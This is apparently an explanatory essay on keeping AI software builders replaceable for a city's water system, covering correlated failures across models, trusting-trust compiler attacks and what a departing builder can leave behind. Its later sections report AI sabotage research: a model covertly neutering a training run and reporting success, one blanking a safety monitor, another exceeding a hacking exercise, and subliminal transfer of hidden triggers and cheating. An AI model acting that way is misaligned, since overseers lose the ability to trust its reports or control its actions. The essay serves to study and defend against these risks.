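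Hickey acknowledges that this comparison is weak because it involves one experienced developer, hours estimated from the project's records, and no control group. The versions also lack many features of commercial drawing programs, and the fifth, which runs in a browser, is less complete than the others. Even if the estimated saving is several times too high, the actual saving would still be very large. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) supports the basic point, since its agents readily produced enough working versions to run together, although the versions' failures coincided more often than they would by chance.

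The saving depends on the specification. Hickey's has about 23,000 lines, which each version reads at startup to build its panels and tools. All five versions used the same 890 lines of specification for the panel where users choose colours. The OCaml version needed no code of its own for this panel, the Swift version needed 59 lines, and the Rust version needed about 1,300. Hickey could often change how the panel behaved by changing the specification once.

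Testing did not become quick in the same way. Automated tests caught many faults, but a person had to look at the screen to catch others, and this manual testing took more of Hickey's time than writing either the specification or the code. The colour panel alone has 98 numbered scenarios, so one full pass through five versions means 490 checks. A city with three versions of its pump schedule would likewise have to test all three after every change, and a mistake there matters more than one in a colour panel.

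It is also uncertain how much work the four full versions will take to maintain. Each has between 59,000 and 95,000 lines of code, much of it specific to one platform, and will need repairs as the tools it depends on change. Hickey built them in seven weeks and has not yet had to maintain them over a period of years.

According to Hickey, a second version exposed most of the gaps in the specification by revealing choices in the first that nobody had noticed. A third revealed subtler problems, and further versions mainly confirmed that earlier corrections had carried over. Hickey recommends three versions, but two may be enough for a city that wants to know whether its specification is complete.

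However, Claude wrote all five of Hickey's versions, so they would all have lost their maintainer at once if Anthropic had withdrawn the model. The versions also share an interpreter of about 12,500 lines that turns the specification into a working program, and whoever maintains it is in much the same position as the maintainer of an integration layer. To make its builders replaceable, the city would have to give the second version to a different vendor's model and pay for that model to learn the background.

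Cheap versions could still reduce the city's switching cost in another way. If a new builder can write a component afresh from the specification, it does not have to understand the old code. Suppose taking over the existing schedule would cost the city 20 units, while writing and testing a new one would cost 8. The city would choose the new one, so the incumbent could extract at most 8 units, however tangled the old code became.

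This works only if the specification contains everything that matters, including the rule that the two pumps must never run together. A builder could keep itself indispensable by leaving such rules in the code and out of the specification. Occasionally having another builder write a second version, while the first builder is still available to answer questions, would reveal many of these omissions.

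Hickey's method suits software that people can describe as a set of panels, tools and responses, but it may not suit programs that control something in real time. The operator screen would probably be easy to rewrite, and the pump schedule much harder. A new schedule would also need the same trials on simulated pumps as any other before the city could trust it with real pumps.

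## Whether different AI builders make different mistakes

The proposal's third premise is that builders differ enough for one to stand in for another. If builder A's pump schedule goes wrong whenever a tank is out of service, and builder B would make the same mistake, the city gains little by replacing A with B. Engineers have studied much the same question for decades, because N-version programming is worth its cost only if separately written programs tend to fail at different times.

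### The assumption behind majority voting

Suppose each version of the pump schedule fails on one day in 100. If the versions fail independently, meaning one version's failure makes another's no more or less likely that day, two versions both fail on one day in 10,000. A majority vote among three independent versions can go wrong only when at least two fail on the same day, which happens on about three days in 10,000.

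Engineers first proposed N-version programming in 1978, according to *Reliability via N-version programming?* (The Shape of Code, 2026), but N versions cost about N times as much as one. A few safety-critical systems used a cheaper form with two programs. On the Airbus A310, two programs controlled the slats and flaps, and the system disconnected itself if their outputs differed by too much (Knight and Leveson, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, 1986). On Swedish railways around Gothenburg, signals turned red if two programs disagreed.

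Neither system needed a vote, because stopping was safe. The city could similarly compare two versions of its schedule and fall back on a fixed timetable whenever they disagreed widely. But agreement is reassuring only if the two versions rarely make the same mistake. Some engineers were so confident of this that they wanted to relax the standard for each version, and one suggestion was to buy versions from hobbyists by mail order.

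### Twenty-seven programs from one specification

Knight and Leveson tested the assumption directly. They asked 27 students, nine at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, to write the same program without discussing it with each other. The program uses radar data to decide whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. It checks 15 conditions, such as whether a set of points fits inside a circle of a given radius, and produces 241 results.

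Each program first had to pass 200 random tests. The researchers then ran all 27 on a million more, and counted a failure whenever any of a program's 241 results differed from the reference program's. They estimated that a real system would take about 20 years to encounter a million such events.

The programs were very reliable individually. Six never failed, and even the worst was right on 99% of the tests. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests, and the statistic Knight and Leveson report implies that this would have happened on about 126 tests if the programs had failed independently. On two of the tests, eight programs failed at once.

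The shared failures involved programs from both universities, so a common teacher does not explain them. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is correct in exact arithmetic but not when a computer rounds its numbers. More than one student forgot that three points lie on a line when the angle between them is 180 degrees as well as zero. About half of the faults occurred in two or more programs.

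Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem may be hard for everybody. They also suggest that ordinary testing may catch the unusual mistakes first and leave the common ones, so the faults that remain become more alike as programs improve. That would be a problem for a city that tests every builder's work before accepting it.

*Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) reports that voting still helped in this experiment. Groups of three programs failed, on average, about a tenth as often as single programs, though some groups were considerably less reliable than some single programs.

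### Why separate teams fail together

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had already worked out how programs could fail together even if their authors never communicated. Their model, as Littlewood and colleagues explain it, starts from the difficulty of each input. Let θ(*x*) be the chance that a newly written program fails on input *x*. If two teams work separately, both of their programs fail on *x* with chance θ(*x*)². Averaging over all inputs gives

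P(both fail) = (mean of θ)² + variance of θ

The first term is the value expected if failures were independent. The variance measures how much difficulty differs between inputs, and it is never negative. Two programs written in the same way therefore fail independently only if every input is equally difficult, which is very unlikely.

For example, suppose one day in ten is hard for the pump schedule. A new version fails on a hard day with chance 0.1 and never fails on any other day, so its overall chance of failure is 0.01. If failures were independent, two versions would both fail with chance 0.01² = 0.0001. In fact they both fail with chance 0.1 × 0.1² = 0.001, ten times as high. The difference of 0.0009 is the variance of θ.

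This happens because A's failure is evidence of a hard day. Before the city knows how A did, it should give B a 1% chance of failing. If it learns that A has failed, it should raise that to 10%. But B still succeeds on nine in ten of the days when A fails. With three versions and a vote, the city would have a bad schedule on up to 28 days in 10,000. That is far more than the three it would have if the versions failed independently, but far fewer than the 100 it would have with one version.

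A second version helps less when the difficulty is concentrated in a few days. If every version failed on the same one day in 100 and on no other, each would have a 1% chance of failing on a random day, but adding a second version would not prevent any failures.

Bev Littlewood and Douglas Miller later extended the model to programs that people write by different methods, with difficulties θ_A and θ_B. The formula becomes

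P(both fail) = (mean of θ_A) × (mean of θ_B) + covariance of θ_A and θ_B

The covariance is positive if the same inputs tend to be hard for both methods, and negative if inputs that are hard for one tend to be easy for the other. Suppose A's and B's hard days each make up a tenth of the year but never coincide. The two versions then never fail together, and the covariance is −0.0001. If half of A's hard days were also hard for B, the chance of both failing together would be 0.0005. That is five times the chance if their failures were independent, but half the chance for two versions from the same method.

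A second builder is most useful if it finds different things difficult. But Littlewood and colleagues see no way to justify assuming a negative covariance in difficulty for a real system. They also warn that one method can differ from another mainly by being worse, in which case using the better method twice may help more than combining the two.

The city could try to measure joint failures instead of making assumptions about them, but this takes a lot of testing. Littlewood and colleagues calculate that a system must handle about 4,600 demands without failure before its owner can be 99% confident that it fails on no more than one in 1,000. At one schedule a day, that would take more than 12 years. Testing on simulated days would be quicker, but those days would have to resemble real ones. For life-critical systems, which need far lower failure rates, Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility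 of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify assuming that failures are independent.

### AI agents repeat the experiment

In 2026, *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* gave Knight and Leveson's specification to AI agents. It tried 69 combinations of agent product, model and programming language, using five products, 23 models and three languages. Of the resulting programs, 48 passed the 200 entry tests and went on to a million more tests.

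| | Students, 1986 | AI agents, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Programs in the main test | 27 | 48 |
| Programs that never failed | 6 | 27 |
| Failures of the worst program | 9,656 | 10,469 |
| Tests that two or more programs failed | 1,255 | 429 |
| Number that independence predicts | about 126 | about 115 |

The agents' programs shared 3.7 times as many failures as they would if they failed independently, compared with about ten times for the students' programs. This doesn't show that agents are more independent than students, because the students all wrote in Pascal, and the agents' 13 Pascal programs often failed together. Two or more of them failed on the same test in 419 tests, compared with about three expected if they failed independently. The ratios also depend on how often each program fails, so they are a poor way to rank the two groups.

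Most of the agents' faults concerned two of the 15 conditions, which test whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which is not always the smallest circle that contains them. If the points lie almost on a line, the circle through them is very large, but a circle whose diameter spans the outer two contains all three. The faulty programs therefore reported that points did not fit when they did. In Python, Rust and Pascal alike, exactly 419 tests caused two or more programs to fail, which suggests that this one mistake caused most of the shared failures.

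A smaller group of failures came from the specification, which did not say how to compare two almost equal angles. Two reasonable readings gave different results. Knight and Leveson had debugged this specification before using it and thought that ambiguity caused none of the students' shared faults. Ambiguities can evidently survive careful checking, and the city's own specification probably contains several.

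Changing to a different agent product helped somewhat. When both programs in a pair had at least one failure, they failed on exactly the same tests in 65% of pairs from the same product and 55% of pairs from different products. Of the pairs from different products, 32% showed no tendency to fail together, compared with 12% of pairs from the same product. A city that picks a second product at random could easily get one with the same faults, but it has a better chance of avoiding them than if it uses the first product twice.

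The researchers also formed all 17,296 possible trios of programs and took the majority result of each. The average number of failures in a million tests fell from 387 for single programs to 131 for trios, and 68% of the trios had no failures. The researchers describe this as strong evidence that N-version programming with AI agents is useful.

The averages exaggerate what voting can do about shared mistakes, because one bad program, which its partners could outvote, accounted for more than half of all the failures by single programs. The worst trios still failed on 419 tests, presumably because two of their members had made the same circle error. More than half of the single programs had no failures, so a city that knew which program was best would not have needed a vote. But all 48 had passed the same entry tests, so the city would have had no easy way of knowing, and voting would mainly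 have protected it against choosing a bad program.

This was also only one problem, and its specification has been in print since the 1980s, so some of the models may have learned from discussions of it.

### How much it helps to mix models

*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) covers a much wider range of problems. The researchers had 12 models write programs for 224 contest-style problems in five programming languages. They regard such problems as a best case for independence because each has a clear statement and a single right behaviour. They discarded programs that failed three basic tests, then looked at which of the other tests each remaining program failed.

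The measure was the share of the benefit of independent voting that a group of programs achieved. Suppose single programs are fully correct 88% of the time, and a vote among independent ones would raise this to 98%. A group whose vote was correct 92.4% of the time would have gained 4.4 of the possible 10 percentage points, or 44%.

Groups of three programs from different models achieved 0.44 of the gain, while groups from the same model achieved 0.27. With five programs, the mixed groups stayed at 0.44 and the same-model groups fell to 0.24. Varying the instructions made almost no difference, even when they included a request for an unconventional solution. A city that wants different mistakes should therefore use a different model rather than give the same model different instructions.

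The choice of model matters too. GPT-OSS, an open-weight model from OpenAI, and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash had the least similar failures of any two models. Together they achieved 59% of the possible gain with three programs and 69% with five. Some pairs of weak models achieved almost none of it.

Even so, voting raised average reliability only from 0.88 to 0.90 with three programs and 0.91 with five. No mixture beat the best single model. The strongest combination of two models reached 0.97, while GPT-OSS alone reached 0.98. An operator that only wants correct code should find the best model first, as Nogueira and colleagues advise. The city also needs a second model because the best one may not always be available.

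Failures overlapped more on extreme inputs, such as the largest allowed. On ordinary tests, 66% of pairs failed together significantly more often than chance would predict, compared with 72% on extreme tests. If pump software behaves the same way, a second version will help least in emergencies such as a heatwave or a burst main.

Nogueira and colleagues also examined about 650 faulty programs by hand. On one problem, 34 programs failed in 16 different patterns, yet most had the same fault. The task depended on where values lay in a grid, but these programs used only overall quantities such as the grid's size. Two builders can therefore fail at different times because of the same misunderstanding, and comparing their test results may make them look more different than they are.

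### Pairing a person's program with a model's

These two experiments used only programs written by AI. *Effectiveness of LLM-based Software Diversity for Reliability Improvement* (Almeida, Gashi and colleagues, 2026) compared programs by 14 models with thousands that people had submitted to a programming website before AI coding became common. It used three short mathematical problems and studied pairs that fail only when both programs fail. The city's alarms could work this way, sounding if either of two programs detected low pressure, but its pumps could not, because they can follow only one schedule at a time.

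For one problem, the researchers looked at groups of programs that failed one test in 10,000 on average. If their failures were independent, a pair would fail 10,000 times less often than a single program. Pairs of human-written programs failed 168 times less often, pairs of AI-written programs about 3,300 times less often, and pairs with one of each about 6,300 times less often. In some groups, the mixed pairs failed even less often than independence would imply, so negative covariance is possible in practice.

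People and models found different tests hard. On one problem, about 43% of the human programs failed each of 3,725 tests out of 5,000, compared with only about 2.5% of the programs from commercial models. On another problem, the commercial models had trouble with nearly every test and people mostly did not, perhaps because the models did not format the output exactly as required.

These figures can also make a poor partner look good. When the researchers paired human programs with those of small open-weight models on the first problem, the calculated improvement was more than 2.9 million-fold, but they attribute the reliability of these pairs almost entirely to the human programs. The tasks were also tiny, and the people had worked without AI. An engineer who learned about the pumps from an AI builder's notes might make more of the same mistakes as that builder.

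With those reservations, this is the best evidence so far for keeping a person among the city's reserves. Pairs of AI-written programs drawn from the same pool never did better than they would have if their errors were independent, although they often did better than pairs of human-written programs.

Using two programming languages is a cheaper way to seek different mistakes, but the three studies disagree about how much it helps. Almeida and colleagues found that it often helped a great deal, especially with C++ and Java. Nogueira and colleagues found a small benefit: groups in different languages achieved 0.44 of the possible gain, compared with 0.37 for groups in one language. When AI agents repeated the 1986 experiment, 55% of the failing pairs written in different languages still failed on exactly the same tests. The city should not count one model that writes in two languages as two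 builders.

The quality of the specification may matter as much as the choice of builder, and a city can improve it whichever builders it hires. Almeida and colleagues cite a 2005 experiment in which better programmer training, a stable specification and a cleaner process drastically reduced the number of shared failures.

### Whether stronger models fail alike

Vendors replace their models within months, so the city also needs to know whether better models will share more or fewer mistakes. Nogueira and colleagues found that stronger models failed in more distinctive ways and avoided simple errors that weaker models shared. For example, 254 programs for one problem used a method too slow for large inputs. Four models wrote 209 of them, and the strongest models wrote none.

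Research on multiple-choice questions, by contrast, suggests that different models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on about 14,000 questions with four possible answers. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even if from different companies. Kim and colleagues report that *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel and colleagues, 2025) also found more similar mistakes among more capable models.

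The two findings conflict less than they seem to. Kim and colleagues measured whether two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer, while Nogueira and colleagues measured whether two programs failed the same tests. An accurate model misses only a few questions, and many of those probably have a plausible wrong answer that other accurate models also give. If the official answer to a question is wrong, the best models will be marked wrong together for giving the right one.

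The comparison also depends on which models each strong model is compared with. Nogueira and colleagues' 12 models included only a few strong ones and none of the largest available at the time. Pairs of strong models were the most reliable, but they achieved only a moderate part of the gain that would be possible if their mistakes were independent. A strong model could therefore make different mistakes from weak models but similar mistakes to other strong ones. Since the city will probably choose among the best builders it can afford, it should expect them to share many of their remaining mistakes.

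Brand names are little help in finding AI builders that make different mistakes. Kim and colleagues found that a model from Google and one from the company Writer chose the same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public connection between the two. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) likewise treats brand names as weak evidence of independence, because vendors train on overlapping data, build on common base models and use the same tests.

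Comparing builders two at a time can also understate how often they all fail together. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models from 21 providers on difficult mathematics and found that they all failed on the same 5.2% of the problems. A statistical model based on how often each pair failed together predicted only 2.3%. The result rests on 17 problems, but Chen found a similar pattern in code, where all the models failed on the same 7.9% of the tasks. A city with five builders may have jobs that none of them can do, even if every pair seems different enough. A sixth builder of the same kind would probably not help with those jobs.

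At least one model in a large group often gets the answer right, but a vote may not reveal which. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) describes a legal test of 15 models. At least one was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the majority answer was right on only 84.3%, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. When several models were wrong about a question, they picked the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. Software is easier to check, because the city can often run a program and see whether it works, while a legal answer needs an expert to judge it.

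### Ethereum's separately written programs

These experiments used short problems, but Ethereum, the network behind one of the largest cryptocurrencies, has relied on separately written programs every day for years. Several teams write these programs, called clients, from the same public specification, mostly in different programming languages. Computers called validators use the clients to check and vote on new blocks of transactions. The network treats a block as final once validators with at least two-thirds of the money at stake have voted for it.

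In December 2025, shortly after an upgrade to the network, a fault in Prysm, one of the most widely used clients, overloaded the computers running it by making them repeatedly rebuild old records of the network's state. Participation in the votes fell to about 75%. The other clients did not have this fault, so participation stayed above the two-thirds the network needed while Prysm's users applied a workaround.

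If Prysm had served more than a third of the validators, the same fault could have prevented the network from finalizing any block. A client that accepted invalid transactions would be more dangerous. If two-thirds of the validators used it, they could outvote the correct clients and make the error final. Ethereum's supporters therefore encourage validators to use less popular clients. The city faces the same danger if it has three versions of its alarms but two come from the same base model.

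Ethereum shows that several teams can maintain complete versions of one specification for years without becoming so alike that they all fail together. Because the clients all do the same job, a validator whose client fails can switch to another, which is the kind of replacement the city wants. But people founded and ran these teams, so Ethereum is not evidence that AI builders would differ as much.

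### What shared mistakes mean for replacing a builder

Voting works only if most of the versions are right at the same time. To replace a builder, the city needs only one other builder that can do the job and a way to check that the job is done. If B cannot repair the schedule, the city can run its tests, see that the repair has failed, and ask C. Shared mistakes therefore do less harm to a city that wants replaceable builders than to one that relies on a vote.

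The harm also depends on why the city needs the replacement. In the earlier example, each builder's schedule fails on 1% of days, and some days are harder than others. If A's vendor goes bankrupt, B is a good reserve, because the bankruptcy is unrelated to how hard the day is and B's chance of failing is still 1%. If the city turns to B because A's schedule has just failed, B's chance of failing on the same day is 10%, which still makes it a fairly good reserve.

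A successor can also repeat a mistake without anybody noticing. Suppose the specification requires the tanks to be 40% full, and the city means at every moment, so that the fire service has enough water. A reads this as a daily average, and B, which inherits the specification and A's code, reads it the same way. B can repair planted faults, add the new reservoir and keep the pumps running. The city therefore has a working replacement and A has lost the power that came from being needed, but on some evenings the tanks still hold too little water for a large fire.

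Having B review A's work may not reveal the misreading. Kim and colleagues found that models judging other models' answers gave the less accurate ones too much credit, because they marked a wrong answer as right whenever they would have given it themselves. The effect was especially strong when both models came from the same company. The city therefore learns less from B's approval of A's schedule than it would from a test that someone wrote without using either builder.

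The city can estimate how useful B's review is by planting 200 small faults in copies of the software and recording which ones each builder misses. Suppose each misses 20. Nogueira and colleagues use a simple formula for the number that both should miss if their failures are independent, which gives 20 × 20 / 200 = 2. B would then catch 18 of the 20 faults that A misses. If both miss the same 12, B catches only eight, and the city should spend its money on a different reviewer. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* recommends repeating the test whenever a model changes, since an update to either builder could invalidate the old result.

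This measurement covers only faults the city knows how to plant. It would miss the mistake about the tanks if the person planting the faults had read the specification the same way the builders did. To find that mistake, the city could ask an engineer or a fire officer what should happen on particular evenings, write down the answers before any builder sees them, and check each schedule against them.

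## What a departing builder can leave behind

Suppose the city dismisses A in December. B has passed every drill and can maintain all four components, so the city loses almost nothing. But A's misreading of the tank rule may still determine how much water the fire service finds on a given evening, and an account A opened in March may still work.

A builder can keep affecting the city in four ways after it leaves. Its code may contain hidden functions, or its passwords and keys may still work. The specification and tests may lock in its choices. It may have produced training data or models that shape its successors. And the staff may have stopped understanding the system while the builder ran it. Being able to replace the builder doesn't remove these effects, because they don't depend on the city wanting the builder back.

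### A function that leaves no trace in the source

People write programs as source code, which other people can read. A compiler translates source code into the machine code a computer runs, which hardly anybody reads. In the lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (Thompson, 1984), Unix co-creator Ken Thompson showed how to hide a function in a program's machine code without it appearing in the source code.

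Thompson first changed a compiler so that whenever it translated the Unix login program, it added an extra password that he knew. Anyone who read the compiler's source would have noticed, so he added a second change, which made the compiler recognise its own source and insert both changes into the result. After compiling this version once and installing it, he could delete both changes from the source. The installed compiler still inserted them into any new compiler built with it, and it went on adding the password to the login program.

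B could therefore read every line of code that A left and find nothing wrong, if A had also supplied the tools that turn that code into a running program. An AI builder with control of a computer often chooses and installs these tools itself.

### Checking one compiler with another

*Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (Wheeler, 2010) reports that Thompson tried the altered compiler on another group at Bell Labs, which never detected it. The paper develops a defence from an idea that Henry Spencer posted in 1998. The defence requires the suspect compiler, its source code, and a second, independent compiler.

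1. Compile the suspect's source with the suspect itself, and check that the result is identical to the suspect. If it isn't, the build is not repeatable and the later comparison would mean nothing. A corrupted compiler can pass this step.

2. Compile the same source with the independent compiler. This produces a new compiler whose machine code will look different, because a different program translated it. But it should behave exactly as the source describes.

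3. Use the new compiler to compile the same source again. If the suspect is honest, it and the new compiler behave alike, so they should produce the same output from the same input.

4. Compare this output with the suspect, bit for bit. If they match, the suspect contains nothing that is missing from its source. If they differ, either somebody has hidden something or one of the method's assumptions has failed.

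The suspect cannot interfere, because nobody runs it in the second or third step.

The build has to be repeatable, so that the same source and settings always give the same machine code. Even a date stamped into the output would make the outputs differ. The independent compiler must interpret the programming language in the same way and must not contain the same hidden function. It can contain other hidden functions, as long as this particular source never triggers them.

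Wheeler's advice on choosing the second compiler resembles the advice on model lineage. Ideally, no version of the suspect compiler ever compiled it, because the suspect could have planted something in it. An older compiler is better than a newer one, since its developers could hardly have prepared it to protect a program that did not yet exist. An earlier version of the suspect is a weak choice, because an attacker may have corrupted an ancestor of both.

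Wheeler (2009), in *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, gives a formal proof of the method and applies it to four compilers, including GCC, which is widely used in industry, and a small compiler containing malicious changes.

### How far the method carries over to AI-written code

The city can use double-compiling on its compilers. It can also rebuild the pump software from source with tools that A never touched, and check that the result matches what is running. It would then know that the program its reviewers read is the program that controls the pumps.

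The method does not detect a hidden function in the source itself, so somebody still has to read the source. The city also can't use the method to compare two builders. Two compilers can be checked against each other because the source they translate fixes what the result must do, down to the last bit. A specification leaves much more open. If A and B each write a pump schedule from the same specification, the two programs will differ in thousands of harmless ways, so a mismatch proves nothing. Even one model may write different code when given the same request twice.

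The city could instead compare what the two schedules do. This would find many mistakes but probably not a carefully hidden function. For example, A's operator screen might give full control to anyone who types a certain eight-digit number. There are 100 million such numbers, so a million random tests would have about a 1% chance of finding it.

Wheeler also describes an attack that matters for any handover, in which the attacker adds malicious code to one version of the source and removes it from the next. Anyone who compares only the first and last versions won't see it. A could do something similar without touching a compiler. In February, A might run a version that creates an extra account on the pump server. In March A deletes that code, and in April B inherits clean source and a server that still has the account, which only A knows about.

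The handover drill would probably miss this account, because nothing stops working when it goes unused. The city should therefore keep every version of the source code and have somebody review each change. At every handover, it should rebuild the system on a clean machine, instead of passing on the one A was using, and replace all passwords and keys. It also has to check any accounts that A may have opened in the city's name with outside services, such as a weather data supplier.

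### Whether a new builder would find what the last one hid

A new builder has to read the code anyway, and it has no reason to protect A's secrets unless the two are cooperating. Anthropic has tested an AI auditing agent on models that sabotaged their work openly. One model, asked to fix a safety monitor that kept crashing, made the monitor's checks return empty results, which would stop the warnings as well as the crashes. A person working with the agent caught all three saboteurs in the exercise, but it did not test subtle sabotage.

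Results on harder cases are less encouraging. *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of April 2026* (2026) summarises a test on 11 sabotaged codebases from AI safety research. The best AI auditor scored 0.77, meaning that, given one sabotaged and one clean codebase, it would rate the sabotaged one as more suspicious about 77% of the time. Guessing would score 0.5. People with AI assistance did slightly worse than the best auditor. A newcomer that shares A's blind spots would presumably miss more.

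A newcomer can also look for sabotage in the wrong place. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes simulations in which AI agents worked at a fictional version of an AI company and objected to a planned training run. In one transcript, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro noticed that the training program would use a temporary file, if it existed, without checking its contents, so the model created that file and filled it with zeros. The run finished normally but changed almost nothing, and Gemini reported success. A reviewer who read only the program would have found no malicious line in it.

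Gemini admitted what it had done when the project lead asked whether the run had used the approved file and whether the summary left out any local changes. The city should ask A equally specific questions before A leaves. A may not answer honestly, but asking takes almost no effort.

The argument against rotation is that it gives more builders a chance to hide something. How much this matters depends on where the danger comes from. As an invented example, suppose only a few builders are dangerous, and each builder has a 2% chance of being one that plants a hidden function. If A does all the work for a year, the chance that the software contains such a function at the end of the year is 2%. If four builders take a quarter each, and every newcomer finds and removes an existing function half the time, the chance is 3.7%. Even if newcomers found every hidden function, the chance would still be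 2%, because no newcomer has checked the last builder's work.

Now suppose that all builders are alike and that each quarter of work has a 0.5% chance of adding a hidden function. With a sole builder, the chance that the city is left with one after a year is again about 2%. Rotation reduces this to 0.9% because newcomers remove some of the hidden functions they find, while the number of quarters in which one could be added stays the same.

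The evidence suggests that behaviour depends partly on the model and partly varies between runs of the same model. Gemini secretly interfered in 11 of 20 runs of Lynch and colleagues' scenario, and one other model did so once in 20. The remaining ten models never did in a combined 200 runs, although several openly blocked or changed the work without permission. The researchers had searched for a scenario that would provoke such behaviour, partly by testing on Gemini, so the figures should not be used to rank models. Still, they suggest that it matters a great deal which model the city hires. The same model can also behave differently from one run to the next. *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a hacking exercise in which the UK AI Security Institute gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access and switched off its cybersecurity safeguards. In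 nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and took actions that affected real people and organisations.

The city can get much of the benefit of a newcomer without the extra risk by having it only review the software. A reviewer needs a copy to read, but no live passwords or permission to make changes. The city could let one or two builders make changes and have several others review their work. Full rotation adds the chance that a successor will accidentally disable a hidden function when rewriting the code around it. Wheeler warns against relying on this, because an attacker can plant several functions in case one fails.

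### Choices that survive in specifications and tests

Thompson's lecture gives a harmless example of a choice that persists after its explanation is gone. The C programming language uses short codes for characters that are hard to type, and Thompson wanted to add one for the vertical tab, which is character number 11. The compiler was itself written in C and could not yet interpret the new code, so Thompson first wrote the number 11 into its source. Once that version was installed, he could define the code in terms of itself and remove the number from the source, because each later compiler would get the value from the one used to compile it.

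Software tests can preserve a builder's choices in much the same way. Programmers often create a test by running the current program, recording its output, and treating that output as correct. If A makes 300 tests this way, the tests will require A's treatment of the tank rule. B might read the specification properly and write a schedule that keeps the tanks 40% full at every moment. The schedule fails the tests, and B changes it until it passes.

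Rotation does little about such choices and may entrench them, because the specification and tests stay the same at each handover. After B, C and D have all built on A's decisions, changing the tank rule could mean changing the work of four builders.

Most of these choices will be harmless, and A gains nothing from its misreading of the tank rule. But a builder or its vendor could deliberately make such a choice for its own benefit. For example, a test might require a data format that only the vendor's other products handle well. The requirement would be in plain sight, so reviewers would find no hidden function, and nothing would show that the requirement had been a choice.

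The city can ask where each test's expected answer came from. If a person worked it out from what the city needs, the test is evidence about whether the software meets that need. If it came from the software's own output, the test can show only whether that output has changed. The city should label the two kinds of test differently and let a successor challenge the second kind.

### Training data and models made for successors

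A might also leave training data that changes the next builder itself. The city could ask A for thousands of worked pump problems, and then train its reserve open-weight model on them. AI companies already do this on a larger scale. At Anthropic, Claude models produce training data and write code for their successors.

In 2025 Cloud and colleagues found that a model can pass on traits through data that seems unrelated to them, an effect they called subliminal learning. They told a "teacher" model that it loved owls, had it continue lists of numbers, and discarded any answer that contained anything else. They then trained a "student" model on the numbers. When asked for its favourite animal, the student often named the owl. This happened only when teacher and student came from the same base model, and not, for example, between GPT-4.1 and a Qwen model.

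More worrying traits can pass in the same way. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) trained a teacher model to answer in French whenever a question mentioned a woman's name. Student models that learned only from the teacher's number lists answered in French for 23.5% of such questions, and never when the question named a man or nobody. Like Thompson's password, this is a hidden response to a particular trigger. In another experiment, the teacher cheated at a chess game that it could win only by cheating. Students trained on its numbers tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the same model without that training.

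These students had more to learn from than A's worked problems would offer, because they were trained on the probability the teacher gave to each possible next piece of text as well as the piece it chose. With the chosen text alone, the French response needed a data set 50 times larger and reached at most 17%.

Researchers disagree about how robust the effect is. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) found it only with LoRA, a cheaper method that trains a small add-on, and not when all of a student's parameters were trained. Even with LoRA, the effect usually faded if the student's standing instructions changed after training. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) corrected part of this. When the training speed was adjusted separately for each size of add-on, the smallest add-on produced the strongest effect.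 With the same 25,800 lists from a cat-loving teacher, a student with the smallest add-on named the cat 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a student whose parameters were all trained. Training all the parameters also passed on the preference when the student had far more data. A water department would probably choose LoRA because it is cheaper, so the dispute should not reassure it much.

Choosing a successor from another lineage helps but does not protect completely. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, found no transfer in either direction between an OLMo model and a Qwen model. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found some between small models of different designs. When teacher and student were the same Pythia model, 97% of the students trained on the teacher's numbers preferred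 the teacher's favorite animal more strongly than any comparison student did. Among those students, the median rise in the probability of naming the animal was 35 percentage points. Between Pythia and OLMo models, the share was 14% and the median rise was 2.5 points.

This advantage disappeared when students learned from the teacher's probabilities. The preference then passed in 26 of 30 pairs of different models, and in 13 of those pairs the teacher built from a different model had more influence than one built from the student's own base model. These were mostly very small models with a preference for bears, so the numbers should not be applied to pump schedules. Still, if the city trains a reserve model on A's work, it should choose one from another lineage and train it only on A's text.

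Screening the training data first is worth doing but is not enough. Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues found in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (2026) that data can pass a safety screen and still make a model misaligned.

In most rotations the problem does not have to arise. B's model arrives fully trained and only reads A's code and notes. The notes may mislead it, but reading them does not change its parameters. The city can train its reserve on pump logs and on examples written by its own engineers, and record who made each data set. It has much less control over the vendors. If it replaces A with the next version of the same model, the successor may share A's base and have learned from A's output, the conditions under which traits pass most easily.

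The demand forecast needs the same care if A built it as a trained model instead of ordinary code. Such a model has no readable source code, so B can maintain the program around it and still not know what the model will predict on an unusual day. The safest option is for B to train a new model on the city's own records.

### Staff who no longer understand the system

Rotating builders does not restore the skills that staff lose while AI builders run the pumps. If nobody at the city can check B's work when B takes over from A, B gains the power that A had.

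Frequent changes of builder could even make matters worse, because a run of successful drills may persuade the staff that they do not need to understand the system. But every handover also produces a list of questions the new builder could not answer. Answering them is a good way for an engineer to learn the system, provided the city gives the list to its staff and not just to the next builder.

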